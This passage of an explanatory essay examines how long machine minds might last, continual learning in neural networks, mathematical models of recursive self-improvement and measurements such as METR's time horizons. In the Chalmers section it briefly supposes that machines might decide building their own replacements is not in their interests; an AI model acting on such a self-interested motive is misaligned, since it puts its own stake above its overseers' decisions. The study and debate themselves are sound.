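They then put back one cause of ageing, the random mutations that build up in the body's cells, and assumed that medicine could reverse all the others. The median lifespan fell to between 146 and 194 years. The main limits were neurons and heart muscle cells, which do not divide. The liver makes new cells and could keep working for thousands of years. Hughes (2026) reports in *We’ve found the true limit on how long humans can live* that João Pedro de Magalhães, who also studies ageing, considers a limit based on mutations alone highly speculative. The model also excludes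 what Efimov and colleagues call "extravagant interventions", such as replacing cells on a massive scale or moving consciousness onto a silicon chip. Minsky proposes interventions of this kind, replacing worn parts of the brain first with cultured fetal cells and eventually with machinery.

A machine mind's hardware wears out too, but its owners can copy its memory onto new hardware before the old hardware fails. If they do this reliably, the mind's hazard rate need not rise with age. At a constant hazard rate of λ per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), the mean lifespan is 1/λ and the median is (ln 2)/λ. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year, the mean is 1,000 years and the median about 693. The mean is higher because some minds last much longer than most, with about a tenth of all minds passing 2,300 years. Past survival makes no difference to the risk, so a mind that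 had already lasted for 5,000 years would last another 1,000 on average, the same as a new one.

These figures assume that risk depends on calendar time. That is true of fires and earthquakes, but the risk of bad decisions may depend on how much a mind thinks and does. If a mind running a million times faster than ours had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining itself in each subjective year, it would last about nine hours on average. Vinge's guess that a merely fast mind would burn out within weeks would then be optimistic.

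Keeping copies reduces the risk of accidental loss. Suppose a mind has three copies in different places, each with a 1 per cent chance of loss in any year, and its owners replace lost copies at the end of each year. If the losses are independent, all three copies disappear in the same year with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the mind would last about a million years on average. Most of this protection comes from replacing the copies. If nobody replaced them, the last copy would be gone after about 183 years on average.

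But the losses are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that a tenth of each copy's 1 per cent annual risk comes from causes that destroy all three at once, such as a war, an attacker who knows where they are, or the bankruptcy of the firm that stores them. These shared causes would give the mind a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed each year, cutting its average lifespan from a million years to about a thousand. Ten copies would last hardly any longer than three, because extra copies protect only against separate accidents.

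Some errors also spread from one copy to another. If the copies synchronise automatically, a corrupted memory in one soon reaches all of them. An isolated backup avoids this problem but lacks whatever the mind has learned since the last update. Successors that pool what they learn are especially vulnerable, because minds similar enough to do so tend to have the same weaknesses.

### What counts as living for software

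How long a language model lasts depends on whether "model" means the file of weights, a running instance that uses the file, or the line of versions it belongs to. An instance may last only for a single conversation, and what it learns there is lost unless someone saves it. The file lasts as long as someone keeps it. A line such as GPT or Claude may continue for decades, even if each new version is a newly trained network with little of the old one in it.

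Developers withdraw models long before the files wear out. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for October, about six months later, while keeping it in the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Developers can also reverse a withdrawal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it to paying users within days because so many people had complained.

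Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If the company failed, all the copies it holds could be lost together. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded American firms and found that half disappeared within about ten years, whatever their age, which is a roughly 7 per cent chance of disappearing each year. Many of these firms merged or were bought, and a buyer might keep the files. The rate for a large AI company could also be quite different. Models with openly available weights are probably safer, since many unconnected people keep copies.

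A preserved file does not learn, though, so preservation alone is not enough for the posthumanist argument. Developers also usually withdraw a model when they have a better one, so the faster successors improve, the sooner each becomes obsolete, unless it can keep up by continuing to learn.

### Learning for a long time

A long life adds to knowledge only if the learner retains what it learns. Suppose each year a mind learns the same amount and forgets 2 per cent of what it knows. Its knowledge approaches a ceiling of 50 years' worth of learning. After a century it has reached about 86 per cent of this ceiling, and the next nine centuries can add only the remaining 14 per cent.

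Minsky accepts that "longevity is not enough" for humans. He thinks our brains might keep learning for several more centuries before reaching a limit, but he doesn't know what that limit is. People take in information so slowly that storage is unlikely to be the first problem. Losing old knowledge or the ability to learn could become a problem much sooner. Artificial neural networks can have both problems.

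Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge when a neural network learns something new. Standard training adjusts the network's weights to suit new examples without protecting the values it needed for the old ones. A network that can tell cats from dogs may therefore lose that skill while it learns to recognise lorries.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on a set of older questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent when training could change all the weights, but by only 11 per cent when training could change just the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well both ways. Even a loss of 11 per cent would soon add up if it recurred with every new batch of facts.

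Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training neural networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They trained and tested each network on one pair before moving on to the next. Because the tasks did not get harder, a drop in the score on new pairs meant that the network was becoming a worse learner. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a much simpler linear network.

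In a second experiment, the team trained a network on five classes of picture, then added five more at a time. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch. Earlier learning helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to hurt, and by 100 classes the original network was 5 per cent less accurate than the new one.

The most dramatic failure involved a simulated ant-shaped robot learning to walk forwards. When the researchers changed the floor's friction every two million steps, a standard learning algorithm adapted worse and worse. Even when the friction never changed, the ant's walking improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. By then, most of the network's units had become inactive.

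Dohare and colleagues also found remedies. Penalising large weights often helped, but "continual backpropagation" worked best. This is ordinary training, except that every step resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random starting values. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the team tested them, and the researchers say they can do so "indefinitely". Tests on thousands of short tasks cannot establish that, and the networks were small by current standards. A similar study of large language models would have been too expensive.

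Researchers had not settled the matter by 2026. Prakash, He and colleagues' *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) still starts from the fact that networks can become unable to learn new tasks unless someone resets some of their parameters. It traces the failure to the shape of the error surface, which describes how a network's mistakes vary with its parameters. When a new task begins, just before the failure, this surface loses meaningful curvature in most directions, so the usual training method of following the slope downhill stops working. Explaining the failure may lead to better remedies, but it does not show that a system can keep learning for decades.

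Developers have so far mostly worked around both problems. They freeze a language model's weights before release, as Dohare and colleagues explain, and when they have a lot of new data, they commonly discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. Many products in 2025 and 2026 also let a model save notes and read them later. Notes can preserve facts without changing the weights, but they are probably less useful for skills, which are hard to write down. Knowledge therefore survives in the training data and the developers' methods even when individual networks are replaced. A line of successors could accumulate knowledge this way without any of its members living for long, much as human societies do.

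### Making way for new ideas

Long-lived minds could also slow the learning of everyone around them. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this with human scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

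After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The authors infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of the field. Few of the stars had held posts that let them block rivals' grants or papers, so their presence alone seems to have discouraged outsiders.

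The study measured who published and how often others cited them, not whether the field's beliefs became more accurate. The stars also died at the height of their careers, so the result does not show that old scientists cling to bad ideas. It does suggest that an eminent artificial successor could keep learning well and still deter others from trying something different. Such a successor could avoid this without dying by moving to another field every few decades, although its reputation might deter people there too.

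Some people worry that the old must die so that the young can weed out worn-out ideas, which Minsky calls "a sounder concern" than the others he heard. He replies that if humans are approaching their intellectual limits, turnover will not solve the problem, because each new generation will be cut off from the same larger ideas. Even if he is right that replacing people is not enough, a field might still need newcomers. His mind-children might need them too, at least if training on the same material had left the older minds with the same blind spots.

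### Whether a long life would be boring

Minsky presented his ideas to several audiences and polled them informally. At least three-quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether five hundred years would be boring, and what it would be like to outlive all their friends. Minsky was amazed by these answers and suggested that people so resigned to death might be dangerous. His scientist friends said they had enough problems to fill many centuries. Neither group is representative, and people who enjoy solving problems for a living are especially likely to want more time for it.

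Bernard Williams offers a better argument for the audiences' view in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She finally refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

According to Williams, categorical desires give us reason to go on living. These are desires that do not depend on our expecting to be alive anyway, such as the wish to finish a book or raise a child. If a person's character stays fixed, everything that can matter to them will eventually have happened, and their categorical desires will run out. If their character keeps changing, new desires may replace the old ones, but the person who chose to live forever has little reason to look forward to a life spent on aims they do not share.

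John Martin Fischer replies in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that many pleasures are repeatable. Someone may want to climb a particular mountain only once, but can enjoy music or good food again and again if enough time passes in between. The other half of Williams's argument is also doubtful, because most people's aims at 70 differ greatly from their aims at 17, yet few 17-year-olds conclude that they have no reason to reach 70. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024) argues that humans cannot confidently judge whether an ageless life would be better or worse than ours, which counts against both Williams's certainty and Minsky's enthusiasm.

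Williams was writing about endless human lives. A successor with a mean lifespan of a thousand years would not live forever, and its designers might leave out boredom. That could be a mistake if they wanted it to keep learning. Boredom is unpleasant, but it drives people to look for unfamiliar problems. A mind that never felt anything like it might spend most of its life on work it had already mastered.

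## How could small improvements compound into very large change?

Minsky and Moravec both expect very large change to come from many small steps. Minsky says the brain has hundreds of specialised regions, and he expects researchers to try to extend each one as soon as they find out how it works. They would also invent abilities that no brain has had, and connect these through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerves that joins the brain's two halves. None of these additions has to be dramatic, but together they would eventually replace every part of the brain. Whether the original person would still exist is a separate question.

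Moravec's robots also improve in stages. Each new generation does for itself some of the work, such as learning or simulation, that factory supercomputers did for the previous one. Only the fourth generation can reason well enough to follow the order "make a smarter robot". Until then, improvements come from human engineers and from the computer industry, which by Moravec's estimate had made calculation a thousand times better every twenty years for most of the century. Machines can therefore keep getting better from one generation to the next even if no machine helps to improve its successor.

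### Learning speed times lifespan

In the simplest model, what a mind learns in its life, *L*, equals its learning speed *s* times its lifespan *T*:

*L* = *s* × *T*

Humans do not differ much in how fast they learn or how long they live. Minsky thinks even the best prodigies learn no more than twice as quickly as the rest of us. A prodigy who learned twice as quickly and lived for 120 years would learn about three times as much as an ordinary person who lived for 80.

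Suppose artificial successors increase both learning speed and lifespan by 10 per cent in each round of redesign. If each gain is 10 per cent of the current level, *L*, the product of the two, grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 per round. That makes it about 6.7 times its starting value after ten rounds and about 13,800 times after fifty. If each gain is 10 per cent of the original level, speed and lifespan both double after ten rounds, so *L* is only 4 times its starting value. After fifty rounds, both are six times the original, so *L* is only 36 times its starting value. If the gain halves each round, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, *L* never exceeds about 1.5 times its starting value.

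The first improvement is the same in all three cases, so its small size does not show how large the total change will be. That depends on how the gains change from round to round. Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. If they shrink more slowly, from 10 per cent to 5, 3.3 and 2.5 (10 divided by the number of the round), *L* rises without limit, but it takes a thousand rounds to reach 4.4 times its starting value and a million to reach 17.5 times.

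These figures count rounds rather than years. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) shows how much this matters with an example from physics. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction took two minutes to double because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. A gain of 0.06 per cent per generation can therefore be manageable or disastrous, depending on how long a generation lasts.

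Longer lives could slow this compounding. If each mind lived 10% longer than the last, and each round had to wait for the previous mind to live out its life, fifty rounds starting from an 80-year lifespan would take about 93,000 years. To avoid that delay, successors would have to redesign themselves while still alive or hand over to better ones early.

The formula also ignores forgetting. After fifty rounds, a mind that lost 2 per cent of its knowledge each year would know about 150 times as much at the end of its life as the original did, rather than 13,800 times. Nearly all of that gain would come from faster learning.

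### The growing cost of catching up

A learner can build on what others have discovered, but absorbing that knowledge takes time. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) models what happens when that time grows with the amount of knowledge.

In his main model, individuals must learn discoveries in a fixed order. Each has a fixed amount of effort to use over a lifetime. They first copy what the previous generation knew, then use whatever effort is left to look for the next discovery. Attempting a new discovery takes more effort than copying an old one, and failed attempts take as much effort as successful ones.

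In one set of simulations, each member of a society had a budget of 1,000 units. Copying a discovery used 5 units, and each attempt at a new one used 10. Once the society had 199 discoveries, each member used 995 units copying them and had too few left to attempt a new one, so progress stopped even though nobody had become less able or curious.

Faster learning and longer life both raise this cap. Doubling the lifespan doubles the budget, which raises the cap from 199 discoveries to 399. Halving the effort of copying instead raises it to 397, and doing both raises it to 797. The cap therefore depends on roughly the same product of speed and lifespan as *L*, and if that product stops growing, so does the society's knowledge. In Mesoudi's simulations, larger populations found better versions of each discovery, but the benefit of adding people levelled off once somebody had found the best version.

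Mesoudi's clearest real example is mathematics. British students learn arithmetic, algebra and calculus in roughly the order in which people invented them, and even at master's level they learn nothing from after about 1900. He also cites the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that the age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000. But real societies can get past the cap in ways the model leaves out. People specialise, so no one has to learn everything, and teachers can drop steps that turned out to be unnecessary.

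Mesoudi also tried letting the effort needed for learning fall as knowledge accumulated, as it might after the invention of printing or a new laboratory method. He started with 100 units of effort to copy a discovery and 200 for each attempt at a new one, which would normally have stopped progress at nine discoveries. Knowledge grew slowly, then took off, then levelled off because he did not let either figure fall below 1 unit, so a budget of 1,000 units could cover at most about a thousand discoveries. Without that minimum, learning would have come to require no effort and knowledge would have grown for ever.

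Artificial successors might be able to copy knowledge with almost no effort, since one machine can send it to another as a file. But effortless copying alone would not make progress compound in Mesoudi's model. If each generation had 1,000 units of effort and each attempt at a discovery took 10, it could add at most 100 discoveries, and that limit would be the same for every generation. To exceed it, successors would have to use their discoveries to reduce the effort that further discoveries take.

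### How feedback changes growth

The best-known argument that improvements in machine intelligence could compound comes from Good's 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make.

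Machines that design better machines will produce an intelligence explosion only if the improvements do not shrink too quickly and the time between them does not grow too long. If the first machine has an ability of 1 and its successors have abilities of 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none ever reaches 2.

A simple equation covers many of the possibilities:

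d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*p*

Here *A* is the successors' ability, *t* is time and *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If *p* is 1, the rate of growth is proportional to current ability, so growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, ability still increases, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *p* is above 1, the percentage grows each year too, and *A* becomes infinite after a finite time. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the equation must fail before then.

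The following figures assume that *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

| *p* | *A* after 9 years | *A* after 50 years | *A* after 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 12 | 30 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 148 | 8,100 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 2 | 10 | infinite by year 10 | infinite by year 10 |

After nine years, it would be hard to tell whether *p* was 0.5 or 1.1, but after 90 years the results differ by a factor of more than 300 million. Early improvements are therefore poor evidence about later growth. No value of *p* puts a ceiling on *A*, so if *A* has a maximum, as it does when each percentage gain is half the last, *c* or *p* must change along the way.

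### Solomonoff's infinity and Kurzweil's law

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, constructed a case with *p* = 2. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagines artificial computer scientists working alongside human ones. Let *N* be the size of this combined community, with the human part alone counting as 1, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. His two assumptions are:

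d*N*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *k* × *N*

The first means that the community grows as fast as its sponsors can buy machines, where *R* is the rate of spending. The second means that twice as many computer scientists make computing power per dollar grow at twice the percentage rate. Solomonoff chose *k* so that the human community alone would double it every four years. Together, the two equations give:

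d*N*/d*t* = *k*(*N*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Once *N* is large, the *N*² term dominates, so growth follows the case *p* = 2. For any positive *R*, *N* becomes infinite in a finite time. When *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and *N* becomes infinite after 4.62 years. This takes 11.11 years with a tenth of the spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth, so even a drastic cut only delays it.

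Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He pointed out that such results in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years. He said the most important assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which until then had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies nobody has discovered yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

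Solomonoff's equations also assume that research gets no harder. Suppose instead that each doubling of computing power per dollar doubles the number of researchers needed to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. Then *p* falls from 2 to 1, and the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth. If research gets harder still, *p* drops below 1. But *p* would be higher if, as Solomonoff suggests in an afterthought, a machine with *n* times the capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas that human colleagues cannot put into words.

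*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two kinds of feedback. People use the methods from one stage of technology to create the next, which makes progress exponential. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, they put more resources into it, which makes the exponential rate itself grow exponentially. Kurzweil supports this with data on 49 calculators and computers, in which computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

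This is faster than the case *p* = 1 but eventually slower than any case with *p* above 1. It never reaches infinity, as Kurzweil says. He uses "singularity" to mean a period of growth so steep that it would look infinite to people with today's minds.

Kurzweil estimates that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade, and he seems to apply each decade's final rate to the whole decade. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years, but the total depends much more on whether the doubling continues. If the rate doubled every decade for 50 years and then stayed constant, the century would bring only about 2,000 years of progress.

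Kurzweil accepts that every method of improving computers eventually reaches its limits, but he expects another to replace it. Integrated circuits were the fifth method in his series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Four successful transitions in one industry are some reason to expect a fifth, but his law of accelerating returns doesn't explain why the next method should be ready in time. The law also depends on growing resources, and an industry cannot increase its share of the economy forever.

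### Chalmers's missing premise

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers states the premise that Good's argument lacks. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

Suppose that the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, and that it and every later machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence, it takes 49 generations to reach it. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In this example, the thesis only has to hold for one line of machines for 49 generations.

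Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, 2.5 per cent in the one after that, and so on, intelligence levels off only about 21 per cent above its starting point. But he thinks 10 per cent gains are more likely to produce breakthroughs that lead to larger gains. As evidence, he says that Alan Turing's abilities were only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

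This example shows that a small difference in ability can sometimes make a large difference to what someone designs, but it does not establish that this can happen 49 times in a row. Turing's greater ability was not the only thing that mattered, since he relied on a great deal of existing mathematics and Alonzo Church reached an equivalent account of computation at about the same time. Turing's ability also did not let him produce a more able successor.

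Another difficulty is that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. In chess, for example, exponential increases in computing power seem to produce only linear gains in a program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, according to Yudkowsky. These gains look like diminishing returns on the Elo scale, but they look exponential if we measure a player's expected odds of winning, which multiply by ten with every 400 points.

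Chalmers therefore also states the argument without using the word "intelligence". Machines might use a specific ability, such as programming, to improve that same ability, and other abilities might improve along with it. He doesn't assume that every ability we care about would improve this way, and he thinks the connection is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity for happiness. Likewise, machines might become much better at programming without lasting longer, if the main threats to them were wars or their owners' bankruptcy.

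Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines only get faster. He quotes a version of the speed explosion that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later marked as obsolete. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two subjective years of work by the machines designing the next ones. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so an infinite number of doublings fit into four years.

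A single fixed delay is enough to prevent this. Suppose each cycle includes a year spent building a factory, which faster thinking cannot shorten. The cycles then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one. After about 12 years, the machines are still a thousand times faster than at the start, but their speed now grows exponentially at most and never becomes infinite. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed. He argues only that machines could go far beyond humans before reaching those limits.

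He also thinks an explosion might not happen even if it were possible. Humans might stop building more intelligent machines, or the machines might decide that creating their own replacements was not in their interests. He considers such motives a more likely obstacle than diminishing returns.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's forecasts in an article for *MIT Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near". They argued that his law of accelerating returns was only a generalisation about past progress and could stop holding. They also described a "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves thought this was especially true of the brain, and that faster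 computers would not be enough to produce human-level AI without a much better theory of cognition.

Kurzweil replied that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and a brain also develops through experience. A better reply is that engineers may not need to understand the brain at all, since developers of large language models have made much progress without a complete theory of human cognition. This undermines Allen and Greaves's example but not their general point, because improving a complicated machine could also get harder with each step.

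Yudkowsky notes that many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. A machine that puts *w* units of work into improving itself might therefore get back only log *w*. If *w* is 1,000, it gets back about 6.908 units (using natural logarithms). If it adds those to the original 1,000, the return rises only to about 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle".

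Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect something better. The first is human evolution. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to evolve into *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* took to evolve into *Homo erectus*. Natural selection does not get better at designing brains as brains improve, so if it kept producing substantial gains in cognition, those gains cannot have been getting exponentially harder to find. A designer that did get better might therefore speed up. Yudkowsky admits that his summary of the fossil history is "incredibly oversimplified", and even a more accurate one would be weak evidence about whether gains remain easy to find beyond the human level.

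The second reason is that humans have never been able to redesign their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers all brought further progress, but none of them let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they learn. An AI might be able to do the equivalent of all three. If so, AI could improve faster than we would expect from human history.

### Chollet's objection

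François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, rejected this view in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that no individual had ever designed anything more intelligent than itself. Billions of people had tried to solve the problems they faced, and their abilities came mostly from civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions. He concluded that a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by those surroundings.

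Yudkowsky replied later that year by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains differ from one another far less than they differ from chimpanzee brains. A chimpanzee raised in a human civilisation does not learn physics, so brains must matter a great deal as well as surroundings. This answers the claim that surroundings set a strict limit, but not the claim that one mind cannot get far alone.

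Good's argument is vulnerable to that claim because it starts with a single machine. Solomonoff's is less vulnerable because he starts with the equivalent of ten thousand machines and assumes that a community does the research. If civilisation is what improves designs, a large population of artificial researchers could take part in it or form their own.

Chollet's other argument applies to communities too. Science already improves itself by using its results to improve its methods. Yet according to Chollet, scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of researchers and their spending have grown exponentially. He thinks that as a field advances, researchers have to share results with more people, later discoveries get harder, and each solved problem exposes a new bottleneck.

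Yudkowsky would say that science has never been able to redesign the scientists. But humanity has improved its capacity for research in almost every other way, by training more scientists, educating them for longer and giving them much faster computers. If all this has produced only linear progress, an intelligence explosion will happen only if redesigning the mind brings far better returns than these other improvements have. That is possible, but there is no historical example of it.

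Change could be very large even if it fell short of a singularity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides singularity hypotheses into three parts: a quantity, the claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. In a less dramatic scenario that Yudkowsky calls "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work, and economic growth speeds up without exploding. He attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double. Even if it doubled only once a year, the economy would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

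## What do measurements show about compounding so far?

Whether improvements compound depends largely on how much harder each one is to find than the last. Economists have measured this for human research. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

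They treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Chips kept improving at the same percentage rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the annual decline as about 6.8 per cent, which halves productivity roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in other industries, products and firms. They say growth stayed exponential because large increases in research effort offset the declines.

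A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether exponential growth is the right baseline. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, increasing by a factor of more than 30 million. The next doubling therefore has to add over 30 million times as much density as the first, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. Measured by density added rather than percentage growth, each researcher now achieves nearly two million times as much as a researcher did in the early 1970s.

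An 18-fold increase over 25 doublings means that each doubling raised the number of researchers needed for the next by only about 12 per cent. Better chips do not produce more human researchers, but artificial researchers would run on chips, so twice the computing power per dollar would buy twice as many of them. In Solomonoff's model, a 12 per cent rise in difficulty per doubling would lower the exponent *p* from 2 but leave it well above 1, which is still enough for runaway growth. This is not a forecast, since it treats chip density as a stand-in for computing power per dollar and leaves out the time it takes to build factories. But it means that falling research productivity alone is not enough to refute the posthumanists.

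### The time it takes to reach the frontier

Research may also get harder because, as knowledge accumulates, people have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that each generation of innovators can respond to this growing burden by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly, but that either response reduces what one person can achieve alone. Innovation therefore comes to depend more on teams.

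Jones's earlier study of the rising age of great achievement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011), also found that innovators who start late do not make up for it by producing more after early middle age. Most of the extra time they spend in education is therefore lost from their productive years.

Faster learning and longer life would both help here. A scientist who retires at 70 and begins original research at 30 instead of 24 loses 13 per cent of a research career. A mind that could work for a thousand years would lose 0.6 per cent to the same delay. If it also learned ten times as fast, the extra six years of study would take about seven months. It could also master several fields, so it would have less need for a team whose members each understand one part of the problem.

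These advantages might help much less with the falling productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. A chip designer who already knew everything in the textbooks would still have to make the next generation of chips work, with smaller features and less room for error. Some of the fall in productivity may come from longer training and narrower expertise, but the figure of 18 does not separate this part from the part due to harder problems. We therefore cannot use it to estimate how much productivity a quick and long-lived learner would recover.

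### How long a task can a model complete?

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Human specialists complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and METR uses an average of the successful times as the length of each task. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human specialists, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

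When METR introduced the measure, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later growth was faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every four to five months.

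But the 12-hour figure has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could be from about 3.5 to 5.6 months. The estimate is imprecise because a test needs some tasks the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

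In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in its full title that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

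The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and says the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased. METR agrees that its original tasks are cleaner than most real work, and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. But for compounding, how fast the horizon grows matters more than how long it is now. If the horizon on messy work is a tenth as long but also doubles every four and a half months, it stays about 15 months behind the horizon on METR's tasks. If it doubles more slowly, the gap keeps growing.

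### Straight lines on different scales

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's 2026 pages, the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. That is close to the rate since 2024, so recent progress on the index looks linear.

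The same progress is exponential when measured in hours. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that METR's horizon for 80 per cent success doubles with about every five points on Epoch's index. A rise of 15 points a year is then three doublings, or a factor of eight. If a model with a score of 150 had a horizon of 1 hour, a score of 165 would correspond to 8 hours and a score of 180 to 64. Each fixed gain in points multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, just as a fixed gain in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning.

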